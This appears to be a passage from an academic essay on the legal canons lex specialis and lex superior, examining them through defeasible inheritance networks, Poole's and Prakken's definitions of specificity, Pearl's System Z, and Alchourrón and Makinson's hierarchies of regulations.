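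The presumption works less well when two compatible norms attach different consequences to the same act. A court could, without logical contradiction, sentence a mother under both the Swedish murder rule and the Swedish infanticide rule. The infanticide rule would not be redundant, because it would add to the punishment. Zorzetto points out that non-redundancy gives each norm its own scope but doesn't stop both from applying together. To treat infanticide as a milder alternative to murder, we also need the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same act.

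In some areas of law, lex specialis rests on reasons other than the legislator's presumed rationality. In consumer law, the special rule often prevails because it protects the weaker party, and in military law because it preserves a separate status, so Zorzetto doubts that lex specialis has a single justification. In *El principio lex specialis*, Zorzetto (2024) asks what entitles judges to leave out a general norm that conflicts with no other norm, since judges in a state under the rule of law are supposed to apply every norm in force. Presuming a rational legislator doesn't answer this question, because that legislator also enacted the general norm.

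### Is there any such legislator?

The most obvious objection is that legislatures are made up of many people, who make mistakes. Leszczyński accepts this. He thinks we can find something irrational in every legislative act, and that "the legislator" becomes harder to identify as a political system becomes more democratic and more people take part. He treats the assumption of a rational legislator as counterfactual but useful in practice. A scholar may conclude that a statute makes no sense, but a judge has to decide the case and justify the decision by law, which often means what Leszczyński calls "rationalization of the irrational".

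This shows that judges need some way to repair bad statutes, but other assumptions would also work. For example, a judge could suppose that lawmakers think hardest about the cases they specifically mention. That would favour special norms without assuming that lawmakers avoid redundancy. The UN's International Law Commission gives a similar reason for lex specialis, that special rules often suit the circumstances better.

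A more serious worry is that the presumption attributes to lawmakers what interpreters want. Núñez Vaquero (2014), in *Dogmática Jurídica*, remarks that the legislator in this tradition is also just, precise, purposive, imperishable and omniscient, to the point of resembling a god. Scholars who invoke this legislator adapt the law to their ideas of justice or remove its logical defects, and then often present the result as a description. Torres Ortega attributes a similar complaint to Nino, who criticised legal formalism partly for concealing the value judgements in legal reasoning.

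Polish critics disagree about how the presumption affects judges. Lech Morawski objected that it ties them to the author of the text and stops them from correcting bad legislation. Leszczyński thinks it allows them to make such corrections. They may both be right about different judges, since one judge can defer to the imagined legislator while others attribute their own views to her. Núñez Vaquero's complaint applies to judges who do the second.

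Leszczyński's remedy is to attribute rationality to the legal order, which courts help to make, instead of to the legislator. This acknowledges the judges' role more openly, but it also changes what the presumption can support. Non-redundancy is still justified, because we can adopt a policy of giving every norm some effect regardless of what anyone intended. But a legal order has no current will for the later norm to express, so anyone who accepts the remedy would need to defend lex posterior in another way, for instance by the authority of the present legislature.

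### Evidence about drafters

The presumption doesn't depend on how legislatures behave if it is used only as a policy for reading statutes. But the claim that the canons track what lawmakers want is factual and can be tested. If it is true, we should find that drafters search the existing law before they write, expect an exception to defeat the general rule even when they don't say so, and avoid writing provisions that could never apply. We should also find that when they leave an old special rule in place under a new general one, they usually meant to keep it.

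Official instructions to drafters are poor evidence for any of this. Poland has a regulation on legislative technique, and Brazil requires explicit lists of repealed laws, but people write such rules partly because drafters don't always do these things unprompted. Surveys of drafters are better evidence, and comparisons of their working papers with the resulting statutes would be better still. The most useful cases would be those where a new general rule conflicted with an old special one, because we could check whether the drafters kept the special rule on purpose or never noticed it.

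## Specificity as a principle of inference

Lex specialis may not need a legislator. Nobody enacted the rules that birds fly and that penguins don't, but anyone who accepts both and learns that Pat is a penguin will conclude that Pat can't fly. Many logicians and computer scientists have therefore treated the preference for the more specific rule as part of reasoning well with rules that have exceptions. If they are right, a program should be able to work out which rule is more specific from the rules themselves, without anyone adding an ordering by hand, but this turned out to be surprisingly hard.

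### Penguins, elephants and marine chaplains

Researchers in artificial intelligence first worked on the problem with inheritance networks, diagrams that link individuals to classes, and classes to broader classes and to properties. Pat links to *penguin*, *penguin* to *bird*, and *bird* to *flies*, while a negative link runs from *penguin* to *flies*. Each individual or class inherits the properties of the classes above it unless an exception blocks them.

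Early programs such as Scott Fahlman's NETL (1979) resolved conflicts by taking the shortest path. The path from Pat to "doesn't fly" has two links, through *penguin*, and the path to "flies" has three, through *penguin* and *bird*, so the program concludes that Pat doesn't fly. Adding a direct link from Pat to *bird* creates a two-link path to "flies" and therefore a tie, even though the new link is true and adds no information.

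The shortest-path rule can also favour one conclusion when neither should prevail. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) describes a man called Dick who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists. Republicans typically favour defence, and people who favour defence typically aren't pacifists. Under this rule, Dick is a pacifist, but only because the description links Republicans to non-pacifism in two steps instead of one.

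The computer scientist David Touretzky replaced path length with "inferential distance". *Penguin* is nearer to Pat than *bird* is if some path runs from Pat through *penguin* to *bird*, and information from the nearer class takes precedence. An extra link from Pat to *bird* does not change this. No path runs from *Quaker* to *Republican* or back, so neither class is nearer to Dick and the conflict rightly stays unresolved.

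Even with inferential distance, inheritance can be defined in several ways. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) compared definitions that all handled redundant links and ambiguity correctly but gave different answers in other cases. In one example, an elephant named Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Elephants are grey, but royal elephants are not. Touretzky's original method leaves Clyde's colour open, because one path from Clyde to *elephant* runs through *African elephant* and bypasses *royal elephant*. Erik Sandewall objected that Clyde is plainly not grey. African elephants are grey only because elephants in general are, and royal elephants are an exception to that rule.

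This is less convincing with different labels. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically don't. The diagram has the same shape as Clyde's, so Sandewall's method implies that George doesn't drink beer, but most of us would be less sure without knowing how much marines drink.

No method that depends only on the shape of the diagram can match both intuitions. Touretzky and colleagues suggest that if marines drink unusually much, the diagram should contain a direct link from *marine* to *drinks beer*. This helps someone who can investigate how much marines drink, but a judge can't add a norm to a statute to get a better result from the comparison.

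The other disagreements are more technical, but one of them matters for any program that reasons about law. Suppose pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans typically aren't, and Dick is a football fan. Suppose also that an unresolved conflict between rules leaves open whether Dick is a pacifist. On one cautious method, nothing supports the view that he is anti-military, so we should conclude that he isn't. On another, he might be a pacifist, so we should suspend judgement about his view of the military too. A legal program faces this choice whenever one conflict depends on another that is unresolved.

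Touretzky and colleagues thought that there might be no single best system, just as there are alternative logics. Their evidence was their own and their colleagues' intuitions about examples, which experiments on ordinary reasoners might not confirm. *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson, 1992) examines problems that arise even in quite simple diagrams.

### Poole's definition

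David Poole wanted a definition of specificity that depended on what rules mean rather than how someone draws them. He treated defeasible rules, which he called defaults, as hypotheses that we may assume as long as they are consistent with the facts and with each other. An argument is then a set of defaults that, together with the facts, entails a conclusion.

Poole also divided the facts into two kinds. Necessary facts hold in every case, for example that emus are birds. Contingent facts hold in the case at hand, for example that Edna is an emu. To compare two arguments, we set the contingent facts aside and ask what would happen in other possible cases, keeping the necessary facts fixed.

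Let A be an argument for some conclusion and B an argument for the opposite. B can apply without A if there is a possible fact F such that:

1. F, the necessary facts and B's defaults entail B's conclusion.
2. F, the necessary facts and A's defaults entail neither conclusion.

Argument A is strictly more specific than argument B if B can apply without A but A can't apply without B. An argument prevails over its rival only if it is strictly more specific. The word "neither" in condition 2 is needed because F could otherwise be B's conclusion, and any argument could then apply without its rival.

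The Dutch researcher Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, tested the definition, in slightly different wording, on legal rules. People who borrow money must pay it back, unless someone else has paid it back for them. Bob borrowed £50 and a third person repaid it:

- *r*₁: borrowed ⇒ must repay
- *r*₂: borrowed, third person repaid ⇒ ¬must repay

If we know only that Bob borrowed money, *r*₁ applies and *r*₂ doesn't. Any set of facts that makes *r*₂ apply includes the fact that he borrowed money, so it also makes *r*₁ apply. The argument from *r*₂ is therefore strictly more specific, so we conclude that Bob owes nothing.

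In Prakken's next example, specificity depends on a necessary fact. Contracts bind only the parties to them, but a contract to rent a house also binds anyone who later buys the house. The conditions of the two rules are "contract" and "house-rent contract", and neither logically implies the other without the necessary fact that every house-rent contract is a contract. Given this fact, "contract" triggers only the general rule, while "house-rent contract" triggers both, so the rent rule is more specific and prevails.

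If someone classified renting a house as a transfer of property rather than a contract, the two rules would no longer conflict. Zorzetto made a similar point about the Brazilian offence of breaking into a home with violence, which counts as special trespass or special coercion depending on the reader. A program can determine from the rules which one is more specific only after someone has classified the things the rules cover.

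Poole thought that his approach had a practical advantage because someone can add an exception without rewriting the general rule, or even knowing that the rule exists. If each exception were instead written into the general rule's conditions, anyone adding one would first have to find every rule it affects.

### Loose bricks

Landlords and tenants give rise to a harder case. Prakken imagines a wall with loose bricks that stands near a road, and four rules:

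- *r*₁: loose bricks ⇒ maintenance deficiency
- *r*₂: loose bricks, near a road ⇒ danger
- *r*₃: maintenance deficiency ⇒ the landlord must act, not the tenant
- *r*₄: danger ⇒ the tenant must act, not the landlord

The argument against the landlord uses *r*₁ and *r*₃, and the argument against the tenant uses *r*₂ and *r*₄. Neither is more specific on Poole's definition. If we know only that there is a maintenance deficiency, the landlord must act and nothing follows from the rival argument about the tenant. If we know only that there is a danger, the reverse is true.

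The tenant would be responsible under the competing definition that Ronald Loui published in 1987. The argument against the tenant starts from loose bricks near a road, a special case of loose bricks, so Loui considered its evidence superior.

Prakken agrees with Poole. The wording of *r*₄ covers dangerous situations in general, whether or not they are maintenance deficiencies, so we can't say that the lawmaker meant it as an exception to *r*₃. This seems right for law. Both sides can accept that the wall is defective and dangerous. They disagree about which duty applies when a situation is both, and where the bricks are is irrelevant to that. Loui's approach makes more sense where the rules estimate what is likely, because an argument that uses more of the evidence is then usually better.

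*On resolving conflicts between arguments* has a simpler definition, which compares single rules. One rule is more specific than another if we can derive the second rule's conditions from the first rule's conditions alone. We can't derive "maintenance deficiency" from "danger", or the other way round, so *r*₃ and *r*₄ tie here too. The definition still handles chains of rules. In one of Poole's examples, university students are typically adults, adults typically have jobs, and university students typically don't. We can derive "adult" from "student" but not the reverse, so the rule about students wins. The paper calls its definition relatively weak and defends it with an example from Gerard Vreeswijk in which a slightly stronger definition leads to counterintuitive conclusions.

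### Prakken's two repairs

Suppose that the road by the wall is hardly ever used, and that a fifth rule covers this:

- *r*₅: loose bricks, near a road, road seldom used ⇒ ¬danger

*r*₅ is more specific than *r*₂, so there is no danger, and the tenant shouldn't have to do anything. But the two complete arguments about who must act still tie when we compare them. In a longer example, Prakken shows that Poole's definition can even favour an argument that depends on an intermediate conclusion that has already lost. Poole had noticed a similar problem, that two arguments can each win their own conflict, but an argument that combines them may fail to beat one that combines the losers.

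Prakken's first repair is to compare arguments step by step. An argument must prevail over competing arguments at each intermediate conclusion, and we reject it as soon as it fails at one. The argument against the tenant fails at the intermediate conclusion "danger", so the landlord must act.

This also handles exceptions to exceptions. If the tenant agreed by contract that later owners of the house would not be bound, a third rule overrides the rent rule, and the general rule that contracts bind only the parties again gives the right answer.

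His second repair concerns what a default is. Poole wrote defaults as ordinary conditionals of classical logic, which are true unless the condition holds and the conclusion doesn't. Now take a man who kills an attacker:

- killed → guilty
- killed and self-defence → not guilty
- defended himself against an attack → self-defence

The killing and the general rule entail that the man is guilty. If he killed and is guilty, the self-defence exception entails that he didn't act in self-defence. The two rules about guilt therefore produce an argument about what happened during the fight, and under the step-by-step method that argument is enough to stop his acquittal, because it leaves the intermediate conclusion "self-defence" in dispute. Prakken points out that lawyers never argue like this.

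The general rule can also count against its own exception, just as the tax norm in classical logic contradicts the exemption for the unemployed.

So Prakken replaced the conditionals with the defaults of Raymond Reiter's default logic. A default is an inference rule that lets us infer a conclusion when its condition holds and the conclusion is consistent with our other beliefs. It doesn't let us infer that the condition is false because the conclusion is false. The same is true of the rules written with ⇒ in the defeasible logic described earlier. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* illustrates why this restriction makes sense. People with a driving licence may usually drive, but if John may not drive, it doesn't follow that he has no licence, since he might be drunk.

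Prakken pointed out a flaw in his own 1991 version. If two arguments each attack an intermediate step of the other, we can't tell whether one is acceptable without already knowing the answer. Prakken (1993), in *An argumentation framework in default logic*, fixed this by defining the acceptable arguments as the smallest set that meets his conditions, which excludes both arguments.

Prakken gave two definitions in 1991 that differ on what a program may conclude when equally strong arguments conflict, and he asks programmers to choose between them. Suppose two such arguments leave it uncertain whether a contract is a lease, but the customer must return the goods at the end either way. Under one definition, the program may conclude that the goods must be returned, because this follows whichever argument wins. Under the other, it may not, because each way of reaching that conclusion rests on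 a disputed step.

### System Z

Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, ranks rules using a test called tolerance instead of comparing arguments. A rule is violated when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. A set of rules tolerates one of its members if, in some possible situation, that member's condition and conclusion both hold and no rule in the set is violated.

Suppose a set contains three rules: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. The set tolerates "birds fly" because a flying bird that isn't a penguin violates none of the rules. It doesn't tolerate either rule about penguins, because a penguin that follows both is a bird that doesn't fly, which violates "birds fly".

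Rules that the whole set tolerates get rank 0. We then remove them and repeat the test with the rest. Without "birds fly", a penguin that is a flightless bird violates none of the remaining rules, so "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" both get rank 1.

Next we score each situation. It scores 0 if it violates no rule, and otherwise one more than the highest rank among the rules it violates. For a penguin there are four possibilities:

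| Situation | Rules violated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, flies | penguins don't fly (rank 1) | 2 |
| Bird, doesn't fly | birds fly (rank 0) | 1 |
| Not a bird, flies | penguins are birds, penguins don't fly (both rank 1) | 2 |
| Not a bird, doesn't fly | penguins are birds (rank 1) | 2 |

We may conclude whatever holds in all the situations with the lowest score. Here there is only one, so we conclude that a penguin is a bird that doesn't fly.

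System Z is probably the best evidence that specificity can come from the rules alone, because nobody had to enter an ordering. Documentation for a formalisation of the theory, *Goldszmidt & Pearl (1996)*, contrasts this with Frank Veltman's work, which reaches the same conclusion about penguins by stipulating an ordering for them.

### The drowning problem

Now add a fourth rule, that birds have wings. A flying bird with wings that isn't a penguin violates nothing, so the new rule gets rank 0. The lowest score for a penguin is still 1, but two situations now have it:

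- A flightless bird with wings violates "birds fly".
- A flightless bird without wings violates "birds fly" and "birds have wings".

The rules that birds fly and that birds have wings both have rank 0, and the score depends only on the highest rank among the violated rules. A penguin already violates the flight rule, so violating the wings rule as well doesn't change the score. We therefore can't conclude that penguins have wings, although no rule suggests that they lack them. Logicians call this the drowning problem, because the wings rule is lost along with the flight rule.

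A natural remedy is to count violations, but the count depends on how the text is divided into rules. The penguin with wings violates one rule of rank 0 and the wingless one violates two, so we prefer the penguin with wings. If the source instead had a single rule that birds fly and have wings, both penguins would violate one rule, and we would again be unable to conclude that penguins have wings.

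The defeasible logic described earlier avoids the drowning problem when the rules are separate. Its superiority relation holds between two particular rules, and no rule conflicts with "birds have wings", so the logic still concludes that a penguin has wings.

Lawyers face the same problem when they ask whether a special law displaces one general rule or the whole general regime. Prakken gives the example of a sales contract under which the seller must deliver and the buyer must pay, but the seller need not deliver if the buyer refuses to pay. If we write the two duties as one rule, the exception defeats the whole rule and the buyer no longer has to pay, but if we write them as two rules, the duty to pay survives. Prakken thinks that logic can't settle whether the duties are connected, and that a formal system should be able to express both answers. This seems right, though a lawyer would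 need a good reason to choose the single rule, since it would let buyers escape the duty to pay by refusing to pay.

The same choice arises for whole areas of law. The rule that a house lease binds later owners conflicts with the rule that contracts bind only the parties, but not with a rule that people may cancel contracts they signed under threat. If the rent law displaced the whole law of contract, a tenant who signed under threat could cancel only if the rent law separately allowed it.

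Specificity alone supports the narrower result, because it is a way of choosing between conflicting rules, and the rule about threats conflicts with no other rule. A legislature can still intend a special statute to be complete, so that the general law no longer applies to its subject. Zorzetto asks what entitles judges in such cases to leave out a general norm that conflicts with no other. The justification has to be evidence that the legislature meant the statute to be complete.

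### Rules that overlap only in part

If one rule concerns Quakers and another Republicans, both Poole's definition and System Z give a tie. Prakken describes the general pattern as two rules with opposite conclusions, one with condition *a* and the other with condition *c*. Each condition triggers its own rule without triggering the other.

Defenders of specificity can say that a tie is correct here. The duty to stop at a red light and the ban on stopping in a military zone are equally specific. But a formal test also gives a tie for Carpentier's norm on wilful killing and the exemption for offenders with a psychological disorder, although most lawyers treat the exemption as special. To get the lawyers' answer from Poole's definition, someone would first have to rewrite the norms in one of the ways Carpentier describes.

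Legislators sometimes settle partial overlaps themselves. Prakken (1993), in *A logical framework for modelling legal argument*, cites section 1624 of the Dutch Civil Code, which applied to contracts that combined a lease of business premises with another type of contract. Neither set of rules was more specific than the other, so the legislature provided that the lease rules prevailed if the two conflicted. Section 1637c was a similar rule for labour contracts.

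### Rival definitions and their costs

The formal definitions also have flaws that appear only in long chains of rules. Ronald Loui and Stiefvater found one, which Prakken presents with letters and we restate here with contracts. A signed document is typically a contract, and a document that mentions a street address typically concerns a house. Contracts don't bind later owners, but contracts that concern a house do. For a signed document that mentions an address, the argument that it binds later owners is clearly more specific, since it uses everything in the rival argument and more.

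But one possible fact, though an odd one, is that the document mentions an address and is a contract if it concerns a house. Given this fact, the argument for binding later owners applies, by inferring a house from the address, then a contract, then that later owners are bound. The rival argument doesn't apply, because it has no rule that leads from an address to a house. Each argument can therefore apply without the other, so the result is a tie.

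Prakken solves the problem by counting a possible fact only if the argument reaches its conclusions by the same rules as in the real case. Loui and Stiefvater solved it differently. Prakken admits that his account of specificity has become rather complex, and attributes this to Poole's definition.

Researchers were still revising Poole's definition more than 25 years later. *David Poole's Specificity Revised* (2013) points out that neither Poole's relation nor a version Guillermo Simari and Ronald Loui published in 1992 is transitive: A can be at least as specific as B, and B at least as specific as C, without A being at least as specific as C. This is a serious fault in a relation meant to order arguments, and the paper proposes a transitive one.

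*The RatioLog Project* (2015) explains specificity through activation sets, the sets of facts sufficient to trigger an argument's defeasible rules. One argument is more specific than another if all its activation sets are also activation sets of the other. The project's ordering can compare more arguments in practice than Poole's original. *Defeasible Logic Programming*, a system that combines logic programming with argumentation, also uses an ordering derived from Poole's, which favours arguments that contain more information or use fewer rules.

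Specificity can be hard to compute. Poole's definition covers all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and Poole notes that no program can always determine whether a set of assumptions in this logic is consistent. Reiter's default logic is even harder to compute with, because no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every conclusion that can be drawn from a set of defaults. This is one reason Prakken suggests that practical programs use a simpler language.

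System Z is easier to compute. With 100 rules, a program needs at most 5,050 tolerance tests, because each round of testing removes at least one rule. Each test can be hard in principle but is quick for simple rules like those about penguins.

Comparing single rules takes less computation than comparing arguments. Ten rules form 45 pairs, but the arguments built from them can form as many as 523,776. *On resolving conflicts between arguments*, which gives these figures, argues that comparing the last rule of each argument is always enough, since we can add an explicit exception wherever an earlier step seems to matter. Given the arguments, its algorithm finds the defeated rules in time proportional to the size of the problem, provided that no argument leads through a loop to its own defeat. With such loops, the problem is NP-hard in general. Someone also has to notice where the extra exceptions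 are needed and write them, which is the work that Poole hoped to avoid.

### Generalisations and norms

Prakken held in 1991 that specificity should be built into the logic and depend only on the meaning of the rules. By 1993 he had concluded that the general structure for comparing arguments was more important than any one standard of comparison. He let users supply their own standards because lawyers also compare norms by rank, by date and by special provisions such as the Dutch one on mixed contracts. The Italian provision on property registers even gives general rules priority over special ones.

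If a statute can reverse the preference for the specific rule, it is hard to see that preference as a law of logic. The reasoning about penguins still feels compelling because, if "birds fly" prevailed for penguins, penguins would typically fly and "penguins don't fly" would be false. Anyone who believes both generalisations therefore has to prefer the one about penguins. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* relies on the similar idea that a rule's conclusion must hold at least in the most specific situation where the rule applies, which is when we know only that its conditions hold.

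If a general norm always prevails over a special one, the special norm becomes useless, but this doesn't lead to a false conclusion. The argument for specificity in inference carries over to law only where we can treat a group of norms as one consistent set of instructions, such as a code that a legislature enacts as a whole.

The park norms from 1990 and 2005 conflict, but neither is more specific than the other. If we enter "vehicles are permitted" and "vehicles are not permitted" into System Z, any vehicle that satisfies one rule violates the other, so the set tolerates neither rule and neither gets a rank. This result is right for generalisations, because nobody can sensibly believe both that birds typically fly and that they typically don't, but for norms it treats an ordinary change in the law as a mistake.

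## Lex superior as an ordering of sources

Parliament, a ministry or the city council could each ban cycling in Hill Park in the same words. The ban's rank against other norms depends on who issued it and how the issuers rank, not on its wording.

### The stepped legal order

Lawyers usually describe a modern legal system as a series of steps, with the constitution at the top, statutes below it, and ministerial regulations and council by-laws below those. The picture owes much to Kelsen and Merkl, but as Guastini (2013) explains in *Lex superior*, they didn't mean quite the same thing by it. For Kelsen, one norm is higher than another if it regulates the making of the other. Merkl added a second relation, in which the lower norm cannot repeal or contradict the higher one.

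Kelsen's sense of "higher" and the one Merkl added give different results in a country with a flexible constitution, which an ordinary statute can change. The constitution is higher in Kelsen's sense because it regulates how parliament makes statutes, but it isn't higher in Merkl's.

Guastini distinguishes four kinds of hierarchy:

- **Formal.** One norm regulates the creation of the other, as a constitution does for statutes.
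- **Material.** A third norm forbids one norm to contradict the other, for instance by letting a court annul statutes that conflict with the constitution.
- **Logical.** One norm is about the other. A repeal clause is about the provision it repeals, and a legal definition is about the norms that use the defined word.
- **Axiological.** Interpreters consider one norm more valuable than the other, as when a court decides that press freedom outweighs privacy in a particular case.

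Lex superior depends on material hierarchy, which doesn't always match other hierarchies, such as formal hierarchy. Suppose the British Parliament passes a statute on legislative procedure, then passes a statute on leases without following that procedure. Guastini argues that the lease statute is invalid, even if no court has the power to declare it so, because the procedural statute is formally higher. Many lawyers would say instead that the two statutes have equal rank, so the later one has implicitly repealed the earlier one under lex posterior. Guastini replies that the statutes don't conflict in content, since the lease statute says nothing about procedure. Parliament's conduct conflicts with the procedural statute, and breaking a rule doesn't repeal it. His distinction between repealing a rule and breaking it seems right, but the lease statute's invalidity makes little difference to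 landlords and tenants if no court can declare it.

Article 138 of Italy's constitution sets the procedure for constitutional amendments, and Article 139 forbids amending the republican form of the state. Both articles are formally higher than any amendment, so an amendment that ignored the procedure or abolished the republic would be invalid. But Guastini thinks that an amendment passed by the proper procedure could change Article 139. If so, lawmakers could abolish the republic in two steps, by first amending Article 139 to remove the ban and then changing the form of the state.

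The Italian Constitutional Court has treated some other principles as so fundamental that no amendment may touch them. Guastini objects that the court has turned its own ranking of values into a material hierarchy that the constitution doesn't contain. Alexy (2003) draws a related distinction in *Balancing and Subsumption* between bringing a case under a rule and weighing principles against each other. A judge who applies lex superior does the former, because she brings a conflict under a rule about conflicts.

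### Is lex superior an empty rule?

To apply lex superior, we have to know which norm is higher. Guastini thinks we can learn this only from norms that forbid one source to contradict another, or that allow courts to annul or disapply the losing source. On this view, we infer that a norm is higher from the fact that it prevails, so he calls lex superior an empty tautology.

He is right about where ranks come from, and in the dispute over assisted reproduction described earlier, two courts ranked the same rule differently. But the canon still has some content. A rule that by-laws may not contradict statutes is about two kinds of source, so a judge can apply it to a by-law that nobody has challenged before.

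Ranks that depend on interpretation also give lawyers room to argue for the result they want. Tonkov (2025) warns in *Types of normative hierarchies* that people who want to justify a norm's validity can manipulate Guastini's four kinds of hierarchy.

### Alchourrón and Makinson's ordering

Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, a chapter of Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic*, showed how a ranking of regulations can resolve contradictions between them. The ranking may reflect the powers of the issuing bodies, or the regulations' dates or specificity. It is a partial order, so some pairs of regulations may be unranked. Two different regulations can't each rank at least as high as the other, so regulations of equal rank are unranked relative to each other.

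We write *a* < *b* if *a* is more exposed than *b*, meaning that it is easier to override, and *a* ≤ *b* if *a* is more exposed than *b* or is the same regulation. A judge often needs several regulations to reach a verdict, so the order has to extend to sets. Alchourrón and Makinson start from the idea that a set is no more secure than its most exposed members:

- Set *C* is **at least as exposed** as set *B* if, for every *b* in *B*, there is some *c* in *C* with *c* ≤ *b*.
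- Set *C* is **strictly more exposed** than *B* if *C* isn't empty and, for every *b* in *B*, there is some *c* in *C* with *c* < *b*.

Take three regulations, and a woman who wants to cycle through Hill Park after dark:

- *s* (statute): anyone may cycle in a public park.
- *m* (ministry regulation): nobody may cycle in Hill Park.
- *b* (council by-law): anyone cycling in a park after dark must use lights.

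The by-law *b* ranks below the ministry's ban *m*, which ranks below the statute *s*. The statute and the ban contradict each other, and the by-law is compatible with either. One way to restore consistency is to find the largest consistent sets, here {*s*, *b*} and {*m*, *b*}, and keep the less exposed one. But each set is at least as exposed as the other, because both contain the by-law, which ranks lowest. The sets therefore tie even though the statute outranks the ban. Alchourrón and Makinson give this example in abstract form, and point out that adding to the ranking can't break the tie because every pair of regulations is already ranked.

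Their other method, delivery, does give a result. A code delivers a verdict if some set of its regulations implies the verdict and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed. The set {*s*} implies that the woman may cycle. Any set that implies the opposite must include *m*, and is strictly more exposed because *m* < *s*, so the code delivers the verdict that she may cycle.

A shortcut for finding everything that a finite code delivers is to work out which regulations survive and what follows from them. A regulation survives if every inconsistent set of regulations contains something strictly lower than it. The survivors are always consistent with each other. Here every inconsistent set contains both *s* and *m*. The statute *s* survives because *m* is lower, but the ban *m* doesn't, because neither *s* nor *m* is lower than *m*.

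The by-law about lights is also lost. The statute and the ban contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so {*s*, *m*} implies that the woman needn't use lights. Nothing in that set is lower than the by-law, so the ordering doesn't protect it. This resembles the drowning problem in System Z, which can't conclude that penguins have wings because they are exceptional birds in not flying.

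Alchourrón and Makinson illustrate the problem with a code in which a contradiction among fundamental laws on the rights of people under arrest prevents the delivery of rules about pets in public places. They propose selecting the regulations relevant to the case and applying delivery only to those. A sensible judge would do the same, but Alchourrón and Makinson give no formal test of relevance.

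### When neither source is higher

Now suppose that the transport ministry issues the permission to cycle (*t*), the heritage ministry issues the ban (*h*), and neither ministry outranks the other. A statute (*u*) that ranks above both norms makes entry to public parks free, and the by-law about lights (*b*) ranks below both. The statute survives because *t* and *h* are both lower, but *t* and *h* do not survive. Under the code, entry is therefore free, but whether cycling is allowed remains unsettled.

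A judge can break the tie by adding either *t* < *h* or *h* < *t* to the ranking. In general, a judge can extend the ranking so that a given set of regulations settles a verdict it implies, as long as the set isn't already at least as exposed as some set that implies the opposite. Alchourrón and Makinson think it helps that a judge can build a ranking by comparing regulations two at a time, and can usually find a reason for each comparison. But the ranking of sources doesn't provide a reason for ranking *t* against *h*. Alchourrón and Bulygin (2018) write in *On the Concept of Legal Order* that logic can reveal such problems but can't solve them alone.

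By 1992, legal logicians had adapted another method, which the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka had developed for default reasoning. It starts with the highest norms and works down, adding each norm that is consistent with those already chosen. In the first example, it adds the statute, rejects the ban and adds the by-law, so the woman may cycle but must use lights. With the two ministries, it produces one set that includes *t* and another that includes *h*. A cautious judge can rely on whatever follows from both sets, including free entry and the duty to use lights.

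Legal logicians applied ordered norms to changes in the law, rules with exceptions, and unclear legal terms, as well as to clashes of rank. When two readings of a term lead to incompatible results, the judge needs reasons for preferring one. These reasons rarely come from the rank of the source, since both readings may be of the same statute.

### Does a consistent constitution make the whole system consistent?

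In *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, Moreso (2013) argues that lex superior also rules out contradictions between norms at the same lower level. He claims that if the constitution is consistent, the whole legal system must be too. He credits the idea to Pablo Navarro.

His example is a family with one higher rule, that nobody may travel on Saturdays, and two lower rules. One obliges the children to go to bed before ten o'clock, and the other permits them not to. The argument runs as follows:

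1. If it is before ten, the children must go to bed, and it is also not the case that they must.
2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if it is before ten, they must travel to St Petersburg.
3. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so before ten on a Saturday they may travel to St Petersburg.
4. The higher rule implies that before ten on a Saturday they may not.
5. The lower rules together therefore contradict the higher rule, so under lex superior they can't both belong to the system.

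Because beds and St Petersburg are only illustrations, Moreso concludes that a consistent constitution excludes every contradiction among the rules below it. This isn't quite true. If the constitution's only rule were about Saturdays, it wouldn't exclude contradictory rules about Mondays, because no case would fall under both the Saturday rule and the Monday rules. This exception matters little in practice, since real constitutions contain rules that apply every day.

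Step 2 is more doubtful. In the defeasible logic described earlier, the two bedtime rules would block each other and nothing about travel would follow. The later Kelsen would reject the step too because, as Carpentier explains, he thought the principle of non-contradiction doesn't apply to norms. Moreso also assumes that a legal system contains every logical consequence of its norms, and acknowledges that the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Andrei Marmor have questioned this. If only enacted norms belong to the system, neither bedtime rule contradicts the rule about travel.

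Even if the argument works, it doesn't determine which bedtime rule to drop. Moreso accepts this and compares it to the repeal of a norm that follows from two others, as in the example of the hunters. But suppose the parents made the rules a year apart. If a norm can't enter the system when it would create a contradiction, the older rule blocks the newer one, which is the opposite of lex posterior. A legal system that follows lex posterior therefore has to remove the older rule first, which settles the conflict without appeal to the constitution.

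### The captain, the major and the colonel

Ranking the norms doesn't settle how to rank conclusions that depend on several of them. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, discuss a well-known puzzle about Corporal O'Reilly, who receives three orders:

- The Captain, who ranks lowest, orders that in winter the heating should be on.
- The Major, who ranks above the Captain, orders that in winter the window should be closed.
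- The Colonel, who ranks highest, orders that whenever the heating is on, the window should be open.

It is winter. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures, each of which follows the ranking but gives a different answer.

**Greedy** repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition holds, unless it would cause a contradiction. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because nothing yet requires the heating to be on. Greedy therefore applies the Major's order, which closes the window, and then the Captain's, which turns on the heating. This triggers the Colonel's order, but Greedy doesn't apply it, because opening the window would contradict the Major's order, which has already been applied.

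**Reduction** starts with a guess at the final answer, such as that the heating is on and the window open. It finds every order that would apply if the guess were right, here all three, and removes their conditions. It then applies them from the highest rank down. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's is blocked, and the Captain's turns on the heating. This matches the guess, so Reduction accepts it. If we guess instead that the window is closed, the same steps open it, so that guess fails.

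**Optimization** first selects the orders that O'Reilly can obey together, starting with the highest-ranking officer's. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heating off and the window closed. He cannot also obey the Captain, so Optimization drops the Captain's order. Only the duty to keep the window closed remains.

| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
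| Greedy | on | closed | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | on | open | the Major's |
| Optimization | no duty to turn it on | closed | the Captain's |

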